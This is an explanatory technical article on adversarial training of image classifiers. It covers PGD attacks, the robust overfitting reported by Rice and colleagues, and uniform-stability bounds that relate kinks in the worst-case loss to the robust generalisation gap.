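# Why adversarially trained models generalise or fail to: uniform stability and benign overfitting

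## Adversarial training, its generalisation gap and the two kinds of theory

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do not change its answers. In image classification, the usual setting, an ordinary neural network may label a photograph correctly but mislabel an adversarial example, a copy whose pixels differ by amounts too small for a person to notice. At every step, adversarial training searches for the change to each image that most increases the current model's error, then updates the model on the changed images instead of the originals.

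Adversarially trained networks resist attack far better than ordinary ones, but they resist it much better on their training images than on new ones. Their resistance on new images also often gets worse if training goes on too long, whereas ordinary training rarely causes a similar decline. Researchers use two kinds of mathematical theory to try to explain when robustness carries over to new data. Algorithmic stability concerns how much a trained model depends on any single training example, and benign overfitting concerns models that fit noisy data perfectly but still predict well.

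### The robust loss and the attack that approximates it

Write θ for the parameters of a model, (x, y) for an input and its label, and ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer on x gets worse. An attacker may add to x any perturbation δ whose size, in a stated norm, is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The robust loss is the worst the attacker can do:

h(θ; x, y) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)

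Adversarial training looks for the θ that minimises the average of h over the n training examples. Since h is itself a maximum, this is a min-max problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, based their study of neural networks on this formulation, which has a long history in robust optimisation. The formulation is attractive because it refers to no particular attack. If the robust loss at x is small, then no perturbation within the budget fools the model at x, whichever attack produces it.

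The two most important norms are the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. The most common benchmark for small images limits the ℓ∞ norm to 8/255, so the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

For a large network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. The standard substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point inside the budget, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, takes a small step uphill, and projects the result back into the budget if the step has left it. Then it repeats, typically ten or twenty times. For an ℓ∞ budget the usual update is

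x ← Π(x + s · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ; x, y)))

where s is the attack's step size and Π is the projection. This version, sign-PGD, uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate, a detail that affects stability as well as speed. A single full-sized step from the original image gives an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Once PGD has found its perturbed image, the training algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step in θ on that image.

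The evidence that PGD comes near the true maximum on a deep network is experimental, and there is no proof. Mądry and colleagues took five images from the evaluation sets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The runs ended at many different points, but their final loss values were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attack using only gradients will not do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. The robust loss measured with PGD is therefore a lower bound on the true robust loss, and accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

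The standard risk is the expected loss on new data without an attack, and the robust risk is the expected robust loss on new data. Each has a training-set version, which averages the same loss over the n training examples. The robust generalisation gap is the robust risk minus the average robust loss on the training set.

### A linear model, where the maximum has a formula

With a linear model and squared loss the inner problem needs no search. The model predicts x·θ, and its residual is r = y − x·θ. A perturbation δ turns the residual into r − δ·θ, so the attacker wants δ·θ to be as large as possible in size and opposite in sign to r. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps |δ·θ| at ε‖θ‖₂ under an ℓ2 budget, and the choice δ = −sign(r) · εθ/‖θ‖₂ reaches the cap. Hence

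h(θ; x, y) = (|y − x·θ| + ε‖θ‖₂)²

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. The cap becomes ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

If θ = (0.6, 0.8), the residual is 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the loss without an attack is 0.5² = 0.25. The ℓ2 norm of θ is 1, so an ℓ2 attack raises the loss to (0.5 + 0.1)² = 0.36. The ℓ1 norm is 1.4, so an ℓ∞ attack raises it to (0.5 + 0.14)² = 0.4096. The attacks differ little with two weights, but with d weights of equal size ‖θ‖₁ is √d times ‖θ‖₂. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, that factor is about 55.

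Multiplying out the square gives r² + 2ε|r|‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖², so the attack acts as a penalty on the size of the weights, and the penalty is heavier on data points that the model already fits badly. The penalty remains even when the model fits a point exactly. With r = 0, the ℓ2 robust loss in the example is still 0.01, and it would be 1 if the weights were ten times larger. A linear model that passes through every data point can therefore be robust or fragile, depending on how large its weights had to become to fit the data.

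A similar result holds beyond linear models, but as an inequality. Suppose a predictor's output changes at most K times as fast as its input, and let R be its average squared loss on the training set without an attack. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that the predictor's average robust squared loss on the same set, under an ℓ2 budget of ε, is at most (√R + Kε)². For the linear model, K is ‖θ‖₂.

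### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the pattern that the theory has to explain. Their main experiment repeated an earlier CIFAR-10 set-up and ran it to the end. They trained a wide residual network (a common image architecture) against a ten-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150, where an epoch is one pass through the training set.

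Up to the first drop in the learning rate nothing looked unusual. Just after it, robust test error dipped to 43.2%. From then on robust error on the training set kept falling while robust test error rose, and at the end of training it stood at 51.4%. Standard test error, meanwhile, improved slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so a practitioner who watched only accuracy on clean images would have seen nothing wrong. Rice and colleagues found the same rise in robust test error on four datasets:

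| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Standard test error at the same two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2%, 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9%, 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3%, 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0%, 50.5% |

The ImageNet row is the least reliable of the four because it comes from further training of a published model, and the final errors varied widely from epoch to epoch. The effect also appeared with ℓ2 attacks but was often smaller. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 128/255, robust test error rose from 28.4% to 31.1%.

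Several simple explanations for robust overfitting fail. The sudden drop in the learning rate is not the cause, because robust test error still turned upwards under smoother schedules, which also gave a worse best error. On SVHN, the rise began before the first drop. A weak training attack is not the cause either. In FGSM training, a network sometimes learns to resist the one-step attack but collapses against PGD, whereas in robust overfitting the test attack is the same as the training attack. Excess network size is also a poor explanation. When Rice and colleagues widened the network, the best robust test error fell, but at every width the final model was clearly worse than the best one during training.

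Early stopping was the remedy that worked. A smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet-18, reached 46.9% robust test error when 1,000 held-out training images were used to decide when to stop, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen with hindsight. Weight penalties and two common kinds of data augmentation did no better than that when training ran to the end. Only adding half a million images with machine-generated labels, combined with early stopping, clearly improved the result, to 40.2%. Early stopping also gave plain PGD training most of the gains that newer methods had appeared to make by 2020. When stopped at the right moment, it matched the 43.4% robust error that TRADES, then a leading refinement of adversarial training, had reported from an early checkpoint.

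Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, replicated the overfitting and measured how it depends on the perturbation budget ε. They trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with the same two drops in the learning rate. At ε = 8/255, robust test accuracy peaked at 47.8% at epoch 108 and ended at 42.5%. Overfitting was comparatively slight at 2/255 and grew more severe as ε rose towards 8/255. It seemed to ease at larger budgets, with accuracy falling from 38.7% to 34.1% at 12/255 and from 31.3% to 28.1% at 16/255.

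Those last figures suggest that robust overfitting grows with ε up to the usual budget and then levels off. Wei and colleagues read them as a weakening of robust overfitting at very large budgets, and the losses do shrink in percentage points, from 5.3 to 4.6 to 3.2. But the best accuracy falls too, and as a share of it the losses are nearly flat, at about 11%, 12% and 10%. Their explanation is that the network first learns features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and later drops them because they keep the training loss from falling further.

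The gap also appears across architectures. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 trained models, seven datasets and ten architectures. Adversarial training improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy and increased generalisation error. Methods that train on random perturbations generalised better but were less robust to worst-case attacks.

Robust accuracy has improved since 2017, when the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against their strongest attacks. Models are now usually compared on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack, an ensemble of several attacks. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the best of the 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, and the average robust accuracy is 53.44%. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on clean images.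 The newest entry dates from 2024, so the best robust accuracy may understate what is possible in 2026. The leader is also a very large network, whereas a ResNet-18 with plain PGD training still gets about 47% under AutoAttack in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

### Capacity and sample size

The classical way to bound a generalisation gap is to measure how rich the set of available models is. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in the set can match +1s and −1s assigned at random to the training examples. A set that can match noise can also match the accidents of a particular training set. For squared losses between 0 and 4, the standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − p, every function in the set has a gap of at most 2R + 4√(log(1/p)/2n), where R is the Rademacher complexity of the losses.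 With n = 50,000 and p = 0.05, the second term is about 0.02, so the bound depends almost entirely on R.

Adversarial versions of this theory replace the loss with the robust loss. How much this increases R depends on the set of functions. For bounded functions with a fixed limit K on their rate of change, More and colleagues prove that, on any sample, the robust losses have at most twice the complexity of the ordinary squared losses. But when the inputs have thousands of dimensions, the complexity of this set shrinks so slowly with n that the bound is useless even without an attack.

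Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that robust learning can require significantly more labelled data than standard learning, even in simple models of the data. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) reports supporting experiments from the same work, in which the robust generalisation gap was much larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The greater need for data helps to explain why a robust network trained on 50,000 photographs falls short, and it is consistent with the gain that Rice and colleagues got from additional images.

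Neither kind of result explains a gap that opens during training. The networks at epochs 101 and 200 have the same architecture and have seen the same 50,000 images, so a bound that depends only on the architecture and on n is the same for both, although robust test error rises from 43% to 51%. A capacity bound can change during training if it covers a smaller set of networks, such as those whose weights stay below some size, because weights grow as training proceeds. Explaining the gap then requires a separate account of why the weights grow as they do, and that account has to come from the training algorithm.

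### Uniform stability and benign overfitting

A training procedure is uniformly stable with constant τ if changing one training example has little effect on the trained model's loss. Specifically, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and any point z, the expected difference between the two resulting models' losses at z must be at most τ. The expectation is over the procedure's own randomness, such as the order in which it visits the examples. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) restates the theorem that the expected generalisation gap of such a procedure is at most τ. The proof swaps a training example for a fresh one. With the robust loss in place of the ordinary loss, the theorem bounds the robust generalisation gap.

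Averaging is about the simplest case. The procedure takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and returns their mean, and the loss is squared distance. Replacing one number moves the mean by at most 1/n, which changes the loss at any point between 0 and 1 by at most 2/n. With 50,000 numbers, the expected gap is therefore at most 0.00004. The distance between the two outputs, here at most 1/n, is called the argument stability. Most proofs about gradient descent first bound this distance and then multiply by L, the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the parameters.

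The number of training steps T is part of the procedure, so stopping the same network at epoch 100 or at epoch 200 gives two different procedures with different constants. Capacity bounds lack this dependence on T. Two runs whose training sets differ in one example can drift a little further apart with every step, and the question for adversarial training is how much faster they drift when each step uses the worst perturbed input.

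Benign overfitting occurs when a model interpolates noisy data but still has a risk on new data close to the best that any model could achieve. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including those with noise or wrong labels. Classical statistics treats this as a mistake because a model that fits the noise should carry it into its predictions. The risk can be standard or robust, and overfitting can be benign for one but not the other. In the linear formula above, the size of an interpolating model's weights affects the standard loss only through the model's predictions, whereas the robust loss also penalises it directly at every point.

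Uniform stability bounds the generalisation gap, while benign overfitting concerns the risk itself, although "generalises well" is commonly used for both. A procedure that ignores its data and always predicts zero is perfectly stable and has an expected gap of zero, but its predictions are worthless. Proving that the risk is small therefore also requires showing that the training loss is small, which is why Xiao and colleagues add an optimisation error to the generalisation gap when they bound the total.

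An interpolating model is the other extreme, because its training loss is zero. If the labels carry noise with variance 0.25, no predictor can have a standard risk below 0.25, so the model's generalisation gap is at least 0.25 even if its predictions are as good as possible. More and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the robust gap. If the model's output changes no faster than its input (K = 1) and ε = 0.1, its robust training loss is at most 0.01, so its robust generalisation gap is at least 0.24. No stability argument can give an upper bound on the gap below 0.24, because the gap itself is at least that large. Whether the overfitting is benign depends on how the robust risk compares with the lowest attainable robust risk, which cannot be determined from the gap alone.

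In the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues measured, robust test error rises while robust training error falls, so both the risk and the generalisation gap increase. A stability bound that grows with T is consistent with this pattern but does not prove it, since an upper bound can grow while the true gap stays the same. Proving that robust overfitting must occur requires a lower bound, or a model simple enough that the risk can be computed directly.

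## Why the worst-case loss makes gradient descent less stable

When two training runs use data that differ in one example, gradient descent on an ordinary convex and smooth loss keeps their parameters close, because a step on an example that both runs share never pushes them apart. The worst-case loss has kinks, points where its gradient jumps, and near a kink a shared step can push the runs apart. The distance between them can then grow at every step of training, not only at the rare steps that use the differing example.

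### From stability to the generalisation gap

Write A(S) for the parameters that a training procedure A returns on the training set S. In symbols, uniform stability with constant τ means that

sup over S, S′, z of E[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)] ≤ τ

where S and S′ differ in one example. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, give a short proof that τ bounds the expected generalisation gap.

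Let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be a training set, let z′₁, …, z′ₙ be fresh examples from the same distribution, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′ᵢ. The expected training loss is the average over i of E ℓ(A(S); zᵢ). Since zᵢ and z′ᵢ have the same distribution, exchanging them doesn't change the expectation, so the expected training loss is also the average of E ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ). The expected risk is the average of E ℓ(A(S); z′ᵢ), because z′ᵢ was not used to train A(S). The last two averages both evaluate the loss at z′ᵢ, and their models come from training sets that differ in one example, so the averages differ by at most τ. The same argument works for the robust loss h.

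### Two runs on a convex, smooth loss

Suppose the loss is convex in θ, and that when θ moves some distance, the loss changes by at most L times that distance and its gradient by at most β times that distance. Both runs start from the same parameters, draw examples in the same random order, and take T steps of size α. At each step there are two cases.

With probability 1 − 1/n the runs draw an example they share, and both take a gradient step on the same function f. For a convex, β-smooth function, the gradients at any two points u and v satisfy

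⟨∇f(u) − ∇f(v), u − v⟩ ≥ ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖² / β

Expanding the squared distance after the step and inserting this inequality gives at most

‖u − v‖² − α(2/β − α) · ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖²

If α ≤ 2/β, the second term does not add to the distance, so the runs do not move apart. This limit is needed because, on the parabola f(θ) = βθ²/2, a step multiplies the distance between two points by |1 − αβ|, which exceeds 1 when α > 2/β. Later papers often assume the stricter α ≤ 1/β.

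With probability 1/n the runs draw the example in which they differ. Each then moves by at most αL, so the distance grows by at most 2αL. On average, a step therefore adds at most 2αL/n, and after T steps the expected distance is at most 2αLT/n. Multiplying by L turns distance into loss:

expected generalisation gap ≤ 2L²αT/n

With L = 1, n = 50,000, α = 0.01 and T = 78,200 (the number of steps in 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images), the bound is 2 × 782 / 50,000, or about 0.03. Using batches does not change the bound, because a batch of 128 is 128 times as likely to contain the differing example, but that example contributes only 1/128 of the gradient.

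Hardt and colleagues also prove bounds for other losses. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at some minimum rate γ, shared steps bring the runs closer together and the bound becomes 2L²/(γn) however long training lasts. Without convexity, a shared step can multiply the distance between the runs by 1 + αβ. At α = 0.01 and β = 1, that factor compounds to more than 10³⁰⁰ over 78,200 steps. Hardt and colleagues avoid this growth by letting the step size fall as c/t at step t, and by using the fact that the runs usually stay identical for a long time before they reach the differing example. For losses between 0 and 1, their bound then grows as T^(βc/(βc+1))/n. This requires very short steps. With c = 1, the 78,200 step sizes add up to about 12, compared with 782 in the convex example.

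### How the attack puts kinks into a smooth loss

The robust loss remains convex, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. It also remains Lipschitz, because if every perturbed loss changes at most L times as fast as θ, so does their maximum. But it loses smoothness, even in linear regression with a single weight.

Take the data point x = 1, y = 1 and a budget of ε = 0.1. The ordinary loss (1 − θ)² is a parabola. By the linear formula for the worst case, the robust loss is

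h(θ) = (|1 − θ| + 0.1|θ|)²

The slope of the worst-case loss jumps from −2.2 to −1.8 at θ = 0, and from −0.18 to 0.22 at θ = 1, where the residual is zero. Both jumps equal 0.4 and occur where the attacker's best perturbation changes sign. At θ = 0 the model ignores its input, so no perturbation affects the loss. At θ = 1, perturbing the input in either direction raises the loss by the same amount.

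With more weights, the kinks come from the term 2ε|r|‖θ‖ in the expanded formula, where r is the residual. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, trace the poor stability of adversarial training to two sources: parameters at which the robust loss has a kink whatever the data, and training points that the model already fits, where r = 0. Under an ℓ∞ budget the norm is ‖θ‖₁, which has a kink wherever any single weight is zero, so the kinks occur on a much larger set.

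In the one-weight example, the kink at θ = 1 is also the minimum of the robust loss, so training moves towards it. If one run is at 0.9999 and the other at 1.0001, a gradient step with step size 0.01 on this same data point moves the first to about 1.0017 and the second to about 0.9979. The runs cross over, and the distance between them grows from 0.0002 to 0.0038. A linear model that interpolates its training data has zero residual at every point, so it is at a kink of all n robust losses at once.

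### The cost of a kink

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how much stability a convex loss loses when it has kinks. Convexity alone still guarantees that ⟨∇f(u) − ∇f(v), u − v⟩ is not negative. In the expansion of the squared distance, the middle term therefore cannot do harm, and what remains is α²‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖², which is at most 4L²α². Each shared step adds at most that much to the *squared* distance, so T shared steps produce a distance of at most 2Lα√T. Adding the steps that use the differing example gives, for examples drawn at random with replacement,

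expected distance ≤ 2Lα√T + 4LαT/n

In the running example, α√T is about 2.8, so the bound on the gap rises from 0.03 to about 5.7. If the parameters stay in a ball of radius 1, as we can assume in this theory, a loss with L = 1 can vary by at most 2 across the ball, so the bound is now vacuous.

The new term does not contain n, so more data cannot shrink it. With a fixed number K of passes through the data, T equals Kn and the term grows as √n. Only smaller steps can reduce it, but training must still reach a low loss. For the excess risk to fall at the best possible rate, of order 1/√n, αT must be at least of order √n to control the optimisation error, and α√T must be at most of order 1/√n to control the stability term. Dividing the first condition by the second gives √T ≥ n, up to constants, so training needs about n² steps. For 50,000 examples, that is 2.5 billion steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁸.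 Xing and colleagues call such a choice impractical.

The √T term reflects growth that can actually occur, at least in high dimension. In the one-weight example, the two runs can only step back and forth across the kink, so their separation there never exceeds α times the jump, or 0.004. With many weights, each step can go in a new direction. Bassily and colleagues built a convex function on which every step is at right angles to the displacement so far, so by Pythagoras T steps of length α add up to a distance of α√T. The construction needs at least min(T, 1/α²) parameters, which is 10,000 in the running example and far fewer than a deep network has.

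That construction concerns ordinary training on a loss that already has kinks. Xing and colleagues adapted it to a differentiable loss on which the attack does the damage. Their upper bound is the one from Bassily and colleagues, applied to the robust loss. For the lower bound they start both runs at θ = 0 and give the ordinary examples a smoothed version of the loss

max(0, θ₁ − x₁, θ₂ − x₂, …)

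with every xⱼ equal to a small number ν that is larger than ε. At θ = 0 all the differences are negative, even after an attack, so a run that sees only these examples never moves. The second training set contains one special example with a linear loss. When that example first comes up, it lifts m of the weights to α/K, slightly above ν, where K is a constant no smaller than √m. These m weights are now tied for the largest difference. On the next ordinary example the attacker breaks the tie by lowering one coordinate xⱼ, which puts the whole gradient on θⱼ, and the step pushes θⱼ down by α. At the following step the attacker picks another coordinate. After t such steps the run has moved by α in t separate directions, while the other run is still at zero. Once T is at least n, the resulting lower bound matches the upper bound up to a constant factor.

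Xing and colleagues' theorem proves that an attack can cause growth of order α√T. This is narrower than their conclusion that adversarial training is less stable than ordinary training, because the construction does not give a loss and a step size for which ordinary training is provably stable and adversarial training is not. Its ordinary loss is differentiable, but the slope has to rise from zero to its full value while a single weight moves by α/K, so β must be at least about K/α. With m = 10,000 this makes αβ at least 100, whereas the guarantee for ordinary training requires αβ ≤ 2.

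### Attacks that miss the maximum

In practice, PGD or FGSM finds only an approximate maximum. Suppose the perturbation it finds is always within a distance Δ of an exact one, and the gradient in θ changes at most κ times as fast as the input. The gradient used in the update can then be wrong by up to κΔ, and convexity does not reduce that error. In a corollary, Xing and colleagues add a term of order κΔαT to the bound on the distance.

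This term grows with T itself and has no factor 1/n. In the running example αT is 782, so with κ = 1 an attack error of only 0.004 contributes more than the kinks do. The result suggests that a more accurate attack during training should narrow the generalisation gap, but the experimental evidence is weak. In a linear regression with 1,000 examples, Xing and colleagues corrupted the exact attack with random noise and repeated each setting 100 times. With the noise, the average gap rose from 0.0854 to 0.0877 at ε = 0.2 and from 0.0631 to 0.0681 at ε = 0.4. The gap had a standard deviation of nearly 0.2 across repetitions, so each average is uncertain by about 0.02. The effect on robust test loss is clearer at ε = 0.4, where the loss rose from 4.929 to 4.940 with an uncertainty of about 0.002. On CIFAR-10, training with a one-step attack sometimes left a much larger gap than training with five-step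 PGD at similar training accuracy. But each network was tested against the attack used to train it, so the two gaps measure robustness to different attacks.

### Noise as a way round the kinks

Kinks in the loss occupy a thin part of parameter space, so a small random push usually moves a point off them. Xing and colleagues use this in an algorithm that, at every step, adds Gaussian noise to each weight and each input coordinate, computes the attack and the gradient at the noisy point, and applies the update to the original weights, without the noise.

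Let p be the probability that the noisy point still falls too close to a kink. For linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, with Gaussian inputs and a sufficiently small step size, the expected distance between the runs is of order

(√p + 1/√n) · α√T + (1/n + p + Δ) · αT

with L and similar constants left out. If p and Δ are zero, the running example gives about 0.013 + 0.016, roughly the level of the smooth bound. But p has to be tiny. At p = 0.001 the expression is already near 0.9, mostly because p multiplies αT. More noise lowers p, but it also adds an error to the training loss in proportion to its size. The guarantee is weaker than uniform stability as well, because it holds for most random draws of the two training sets and not for every pair.

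Xing and colleagues tested the idea on linear regression with d = 10 inputs and n = 1,000 examples. The true weights had length 1, the label noise had variance 4, the ℓ2 budget was ε = 2, and training ran for 500 epochs at α = 0.01, starting from zero. At each step they divided the change in the gradient by the change in the weights, as an estimate of how fast the gradient varies:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Batch size | Mean | Standard deviation | 99.9th percentile |
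|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 178.90 | 22.34 | 323.36 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 174.95 | 20.71 | 247.93 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 167.72 | 19.20 | 234.43 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 163.05 | 34.89 | 337.07 |

The noise reduced the extreme values by about a quarter but hardly changed the mean, because training stays near a kink at θ = 0 throughout. With a budget this large, the robust risk is lowest at θ = 0, since moving a short distance s away from zero lowers the expected squared error by at most 2s but raises the attack penalty by about 7.1s. Without noise, each change in the weights is α times the last gradient, so the ratio is 2/α = 200 when the gradient keeps its length and exactly reverses direction. A mean of 179 is what we would expect if the weights jump back and forth across zero at almost every step, and they evidently still do so with noise.

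The CIFAR-10 results are more encouraging, though no theorem supports them. Xing and colleagues trained a small residual network against an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and measured the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy. Without data augmentation the gap was 38.5 percentage points. Random crops and flips, which they regard as noise on the inputs, reduced it to 14.3, and adding noise to the weights reduced it further to 10.3. Most of the reduction came from a worse fit to the training images. Augmentation lowered robust training accuracy from 75.5% to 50.5% and left robust test accuracy slightly lower, at 36.2%. Weight noise then lowered training accuracy by another 2.5 points and raised test accuracy by 1.5. Weight noise helped more with TRADES and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where it raised robust test accuracy from 57.0% to 61.5%.

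### Assuming the attacker's problem is strongly concave

The kinks also disappear if the attacker always has a single best perturbation. In *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) studied the stability of algorithms for general min-max problems. As Xiao and colleagues describe it, the work covers GDmax, which solves the inner maximisation and then takes a gradient step on the outer problem, much as adversarial training does. If the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, the robust loss is smooth and the bound of order LαT/n holds again.

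Under strong concavity, the attacker has a single best perturbation, which moves by at most κs/μ when θ changes by a distance s. The gradient of the robust loss then changes by at most βs directly and by at most κ²s/μ through the change in the perturbation. The robust loss is therefore smooth with constant β + κ²/μ, and the argument of Hardt and colleagues applies without further changes.

The assumption of strong concavity already fails for linear regression. As a function of the perturbation δ, the loss (r − δ·θ)² curves upwards, which is why the attacker always chooses a perturbation of the largest allowed size and why two opposite perturbations can tie. A network with ReLU activations is piecewise linear in its input, so within each piece the usual cross-entropy loss also curves upwards or is flat. Mądry and colleagues found many separate end points when they restarted PGD, which is further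 evidence against the assumption because a strongly concave function has only one maximum. Subtracting a large enough penalty λ‖δ‖² from the attacker's objective can force concavity. In the regression example, λ must exceed ‖θ‖², but the attacker is then solving a different problem. Xiao and colleagues add that a bound of order LαT/n, the same as for ordinary training, would not explain why adversarially trained networks generalise poorly.

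### A bound that ignores the perturbation budget

The non-smooth bound errs in the opposite direction. Xiao and colleagues point out that it does not depend on ε. At ε = 0 adversarial training is ordinary training, so for a smooth convex loss the bound should fall to 0.03, but it stays at 5.7. It is still 5.7 at a budget of 16/255, where robust generalisation is very poor. It also cannot explain why Wei and colleagues found only slight robust overfitting at 2/255 and much more at 8/255.

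A bound from a different line of work does vary with the strength of the attack. He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, start from differential privacy, which limits how much one training example can alter the probability of any outcome of training. They divide the largest gradient norm during adversarial training by the largest during ordinary training, and average this ratio over the steps. Their bound on the expected gap increases with the ratio and shrinks with the sample size n as √(log n)/n. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the ratio rose with the perturbation budget ε. But measuring the ratio requires running both kinds of training, so the theory does not predict how fast the gap should grow with ε.

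The non-smooth bound doesn't include ε because Bassily and colleagues allow the gradient to change by 2L at every shared step, the most the Lipschitz condition permits. In the one-weight regression, the gradient jumps by 4ε at each kink, which is 0.4 at ε = 0.1 and 0.004 at ε = 0.001.

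## A stability bound that grows with the size of the perturbation

In 2022 Xiao and colleagues derived a stability bound from a limit on how much the gradient can jump, which shrinks as the perturbation budget ε shrinks. For convex losses, the stability bound is the one for ordinary training plus a term proportional to both ε and the number of training steps. They propose this added term as an explanation of robust overfitting.

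### How far the gradient can jump

Suppose that the ordinary loss ℓ is smooth in θ with constant β, and that its gradient in θ changes at most L_z times as fast as the input. (L_z is the constant κ of the previous section, with changes to the input measured in the attacker's norm.) Take two parameter vectors θ₁ and θ₂, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst perturbations of the same example at each of them. The gradient of the robust loss h is the gradient of ℓ at the perturbed input, so it changes in two ways between θ₁ and θ₂. Moving the parameters while keeping the perturbation at δ₁ changes it by at most β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Switching the perturbation from δ₁ to δ₂ then changes it by at most 2L_zε, because two perturbations within the budget are at most 2ε apart. Hence

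‖∇h(θ₁) − ∇h(θ₂)‖ ≤ β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + η, with η = 2L_zε

Xiao and colleagues call a loss with this property η-approximately smooth. When η = 0, the loss is smooth in the ordinary sense. Every loss with Lipschitz constant L has the property with η = 2L, so the condition adds information only when η < 2L.

The one-weight regression shows that the constant can be exact. At the kink at θ = 1, with x = y = 1 and ε = 0.1, the attacker switches between the inputs 0.9 and 1.1. Between these inputs, the gradient changes on average twice as fast as the input. With L_z = 2, the formula gives 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, the size of the jump in the gradient.

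### From one step to a whole run

For a convex loss and step sizes of at most 1/β, a step on a shared example increases the distance between two runs by at most αη. If the two gradients differ by no more than η, the claim follows directly, since the steps themselves then differ by at most αη. If they differ by more, a weakened form of the inequality for smooth losses applies:

⟨∇h(u) − ∇h(v), u − v⟩ ≥ (‖∇h(u) − ∇h(v)‖ − η)² / β

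The right-hand side is large enough to cancel the effect of any difference beyond η. With probability 1/n the runs draw the example in which they differ, and that step adds at most 2αL, as in ordinary training. Adding up the steps and multiplying by L gives

expected robust generalisation gap ≤ L(η + 2L/n) · Σαₜ

where Σαₜ is the sum of the step sizes. At ε = 0 this is the bound of Hardt and colleagues.

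In the running example of 78,200 steps, with L_z = 1 and ε = 8/255, η is about 0.063 and the bound is about 49. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound becomes vacuous after about 1,600 steps, or four epochs. L_z = 1 may also be too small, because an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 55ε in Euclidean distance, and L_z must be large enough to account for the resulting change in the gradient.

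When the robust loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least γ, each shared step also shrinks the existing distance by a factor of 1 − αγ. The distance then levels off, and the gap is at most

Lη/γ + 2L²/(γn)

however long training lasts. Xiao and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting would disappear in this case, although adversarial training would still do worse than ordinary training by an amount of order η. Weak curvature gives little protection. A weight penalty of 5 × 10⁻⁴, the strength used in their experiments, would make γ about 0.0005 if the rest of the loss were convex, and the limit would be about 125.

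Without convexity, a shared step can multiply the distance by 1 + αβ and then add αη. For losses between 0 and B, and step sizes that fall as 1/(βt) at step t, Xiao and colleagues prove a bound of

B/(n − 1) + (2L² + Lηn)T / (β(n − 1))

With B = β = 1, this bound is about 4,900 in the running example, even though the step sizes now add up to only 12. A sharper version uses the fact that the two runs are identical until they first use the differing example. For 78,200 steps on single examples, about a pass and a half through the data, the sharper bound is 0.63. With batches of 128, the runs use the differing example within the first epoch, which removes most of the improvement.

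Approximate smoothness also weakens the guarantee that training converges. For a non-convex loss, Xiao and colleagues can show only that the squared gradient norm falls to a level that depends on η and gradient noise, whereas for a smooth loss it would fall towards zero.

### When to stop training

To bound the robust risk itself, Xiao and colleagues add an optimisation error to the gap. Let D be the distance from the starting point to the best parameters. For a convex loss and a fixed step size, the excess robust risk, which is the robust risk minus the lowest attainable, is at most

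LηαT + 2L²αT/n + D²/(αT) + L²α

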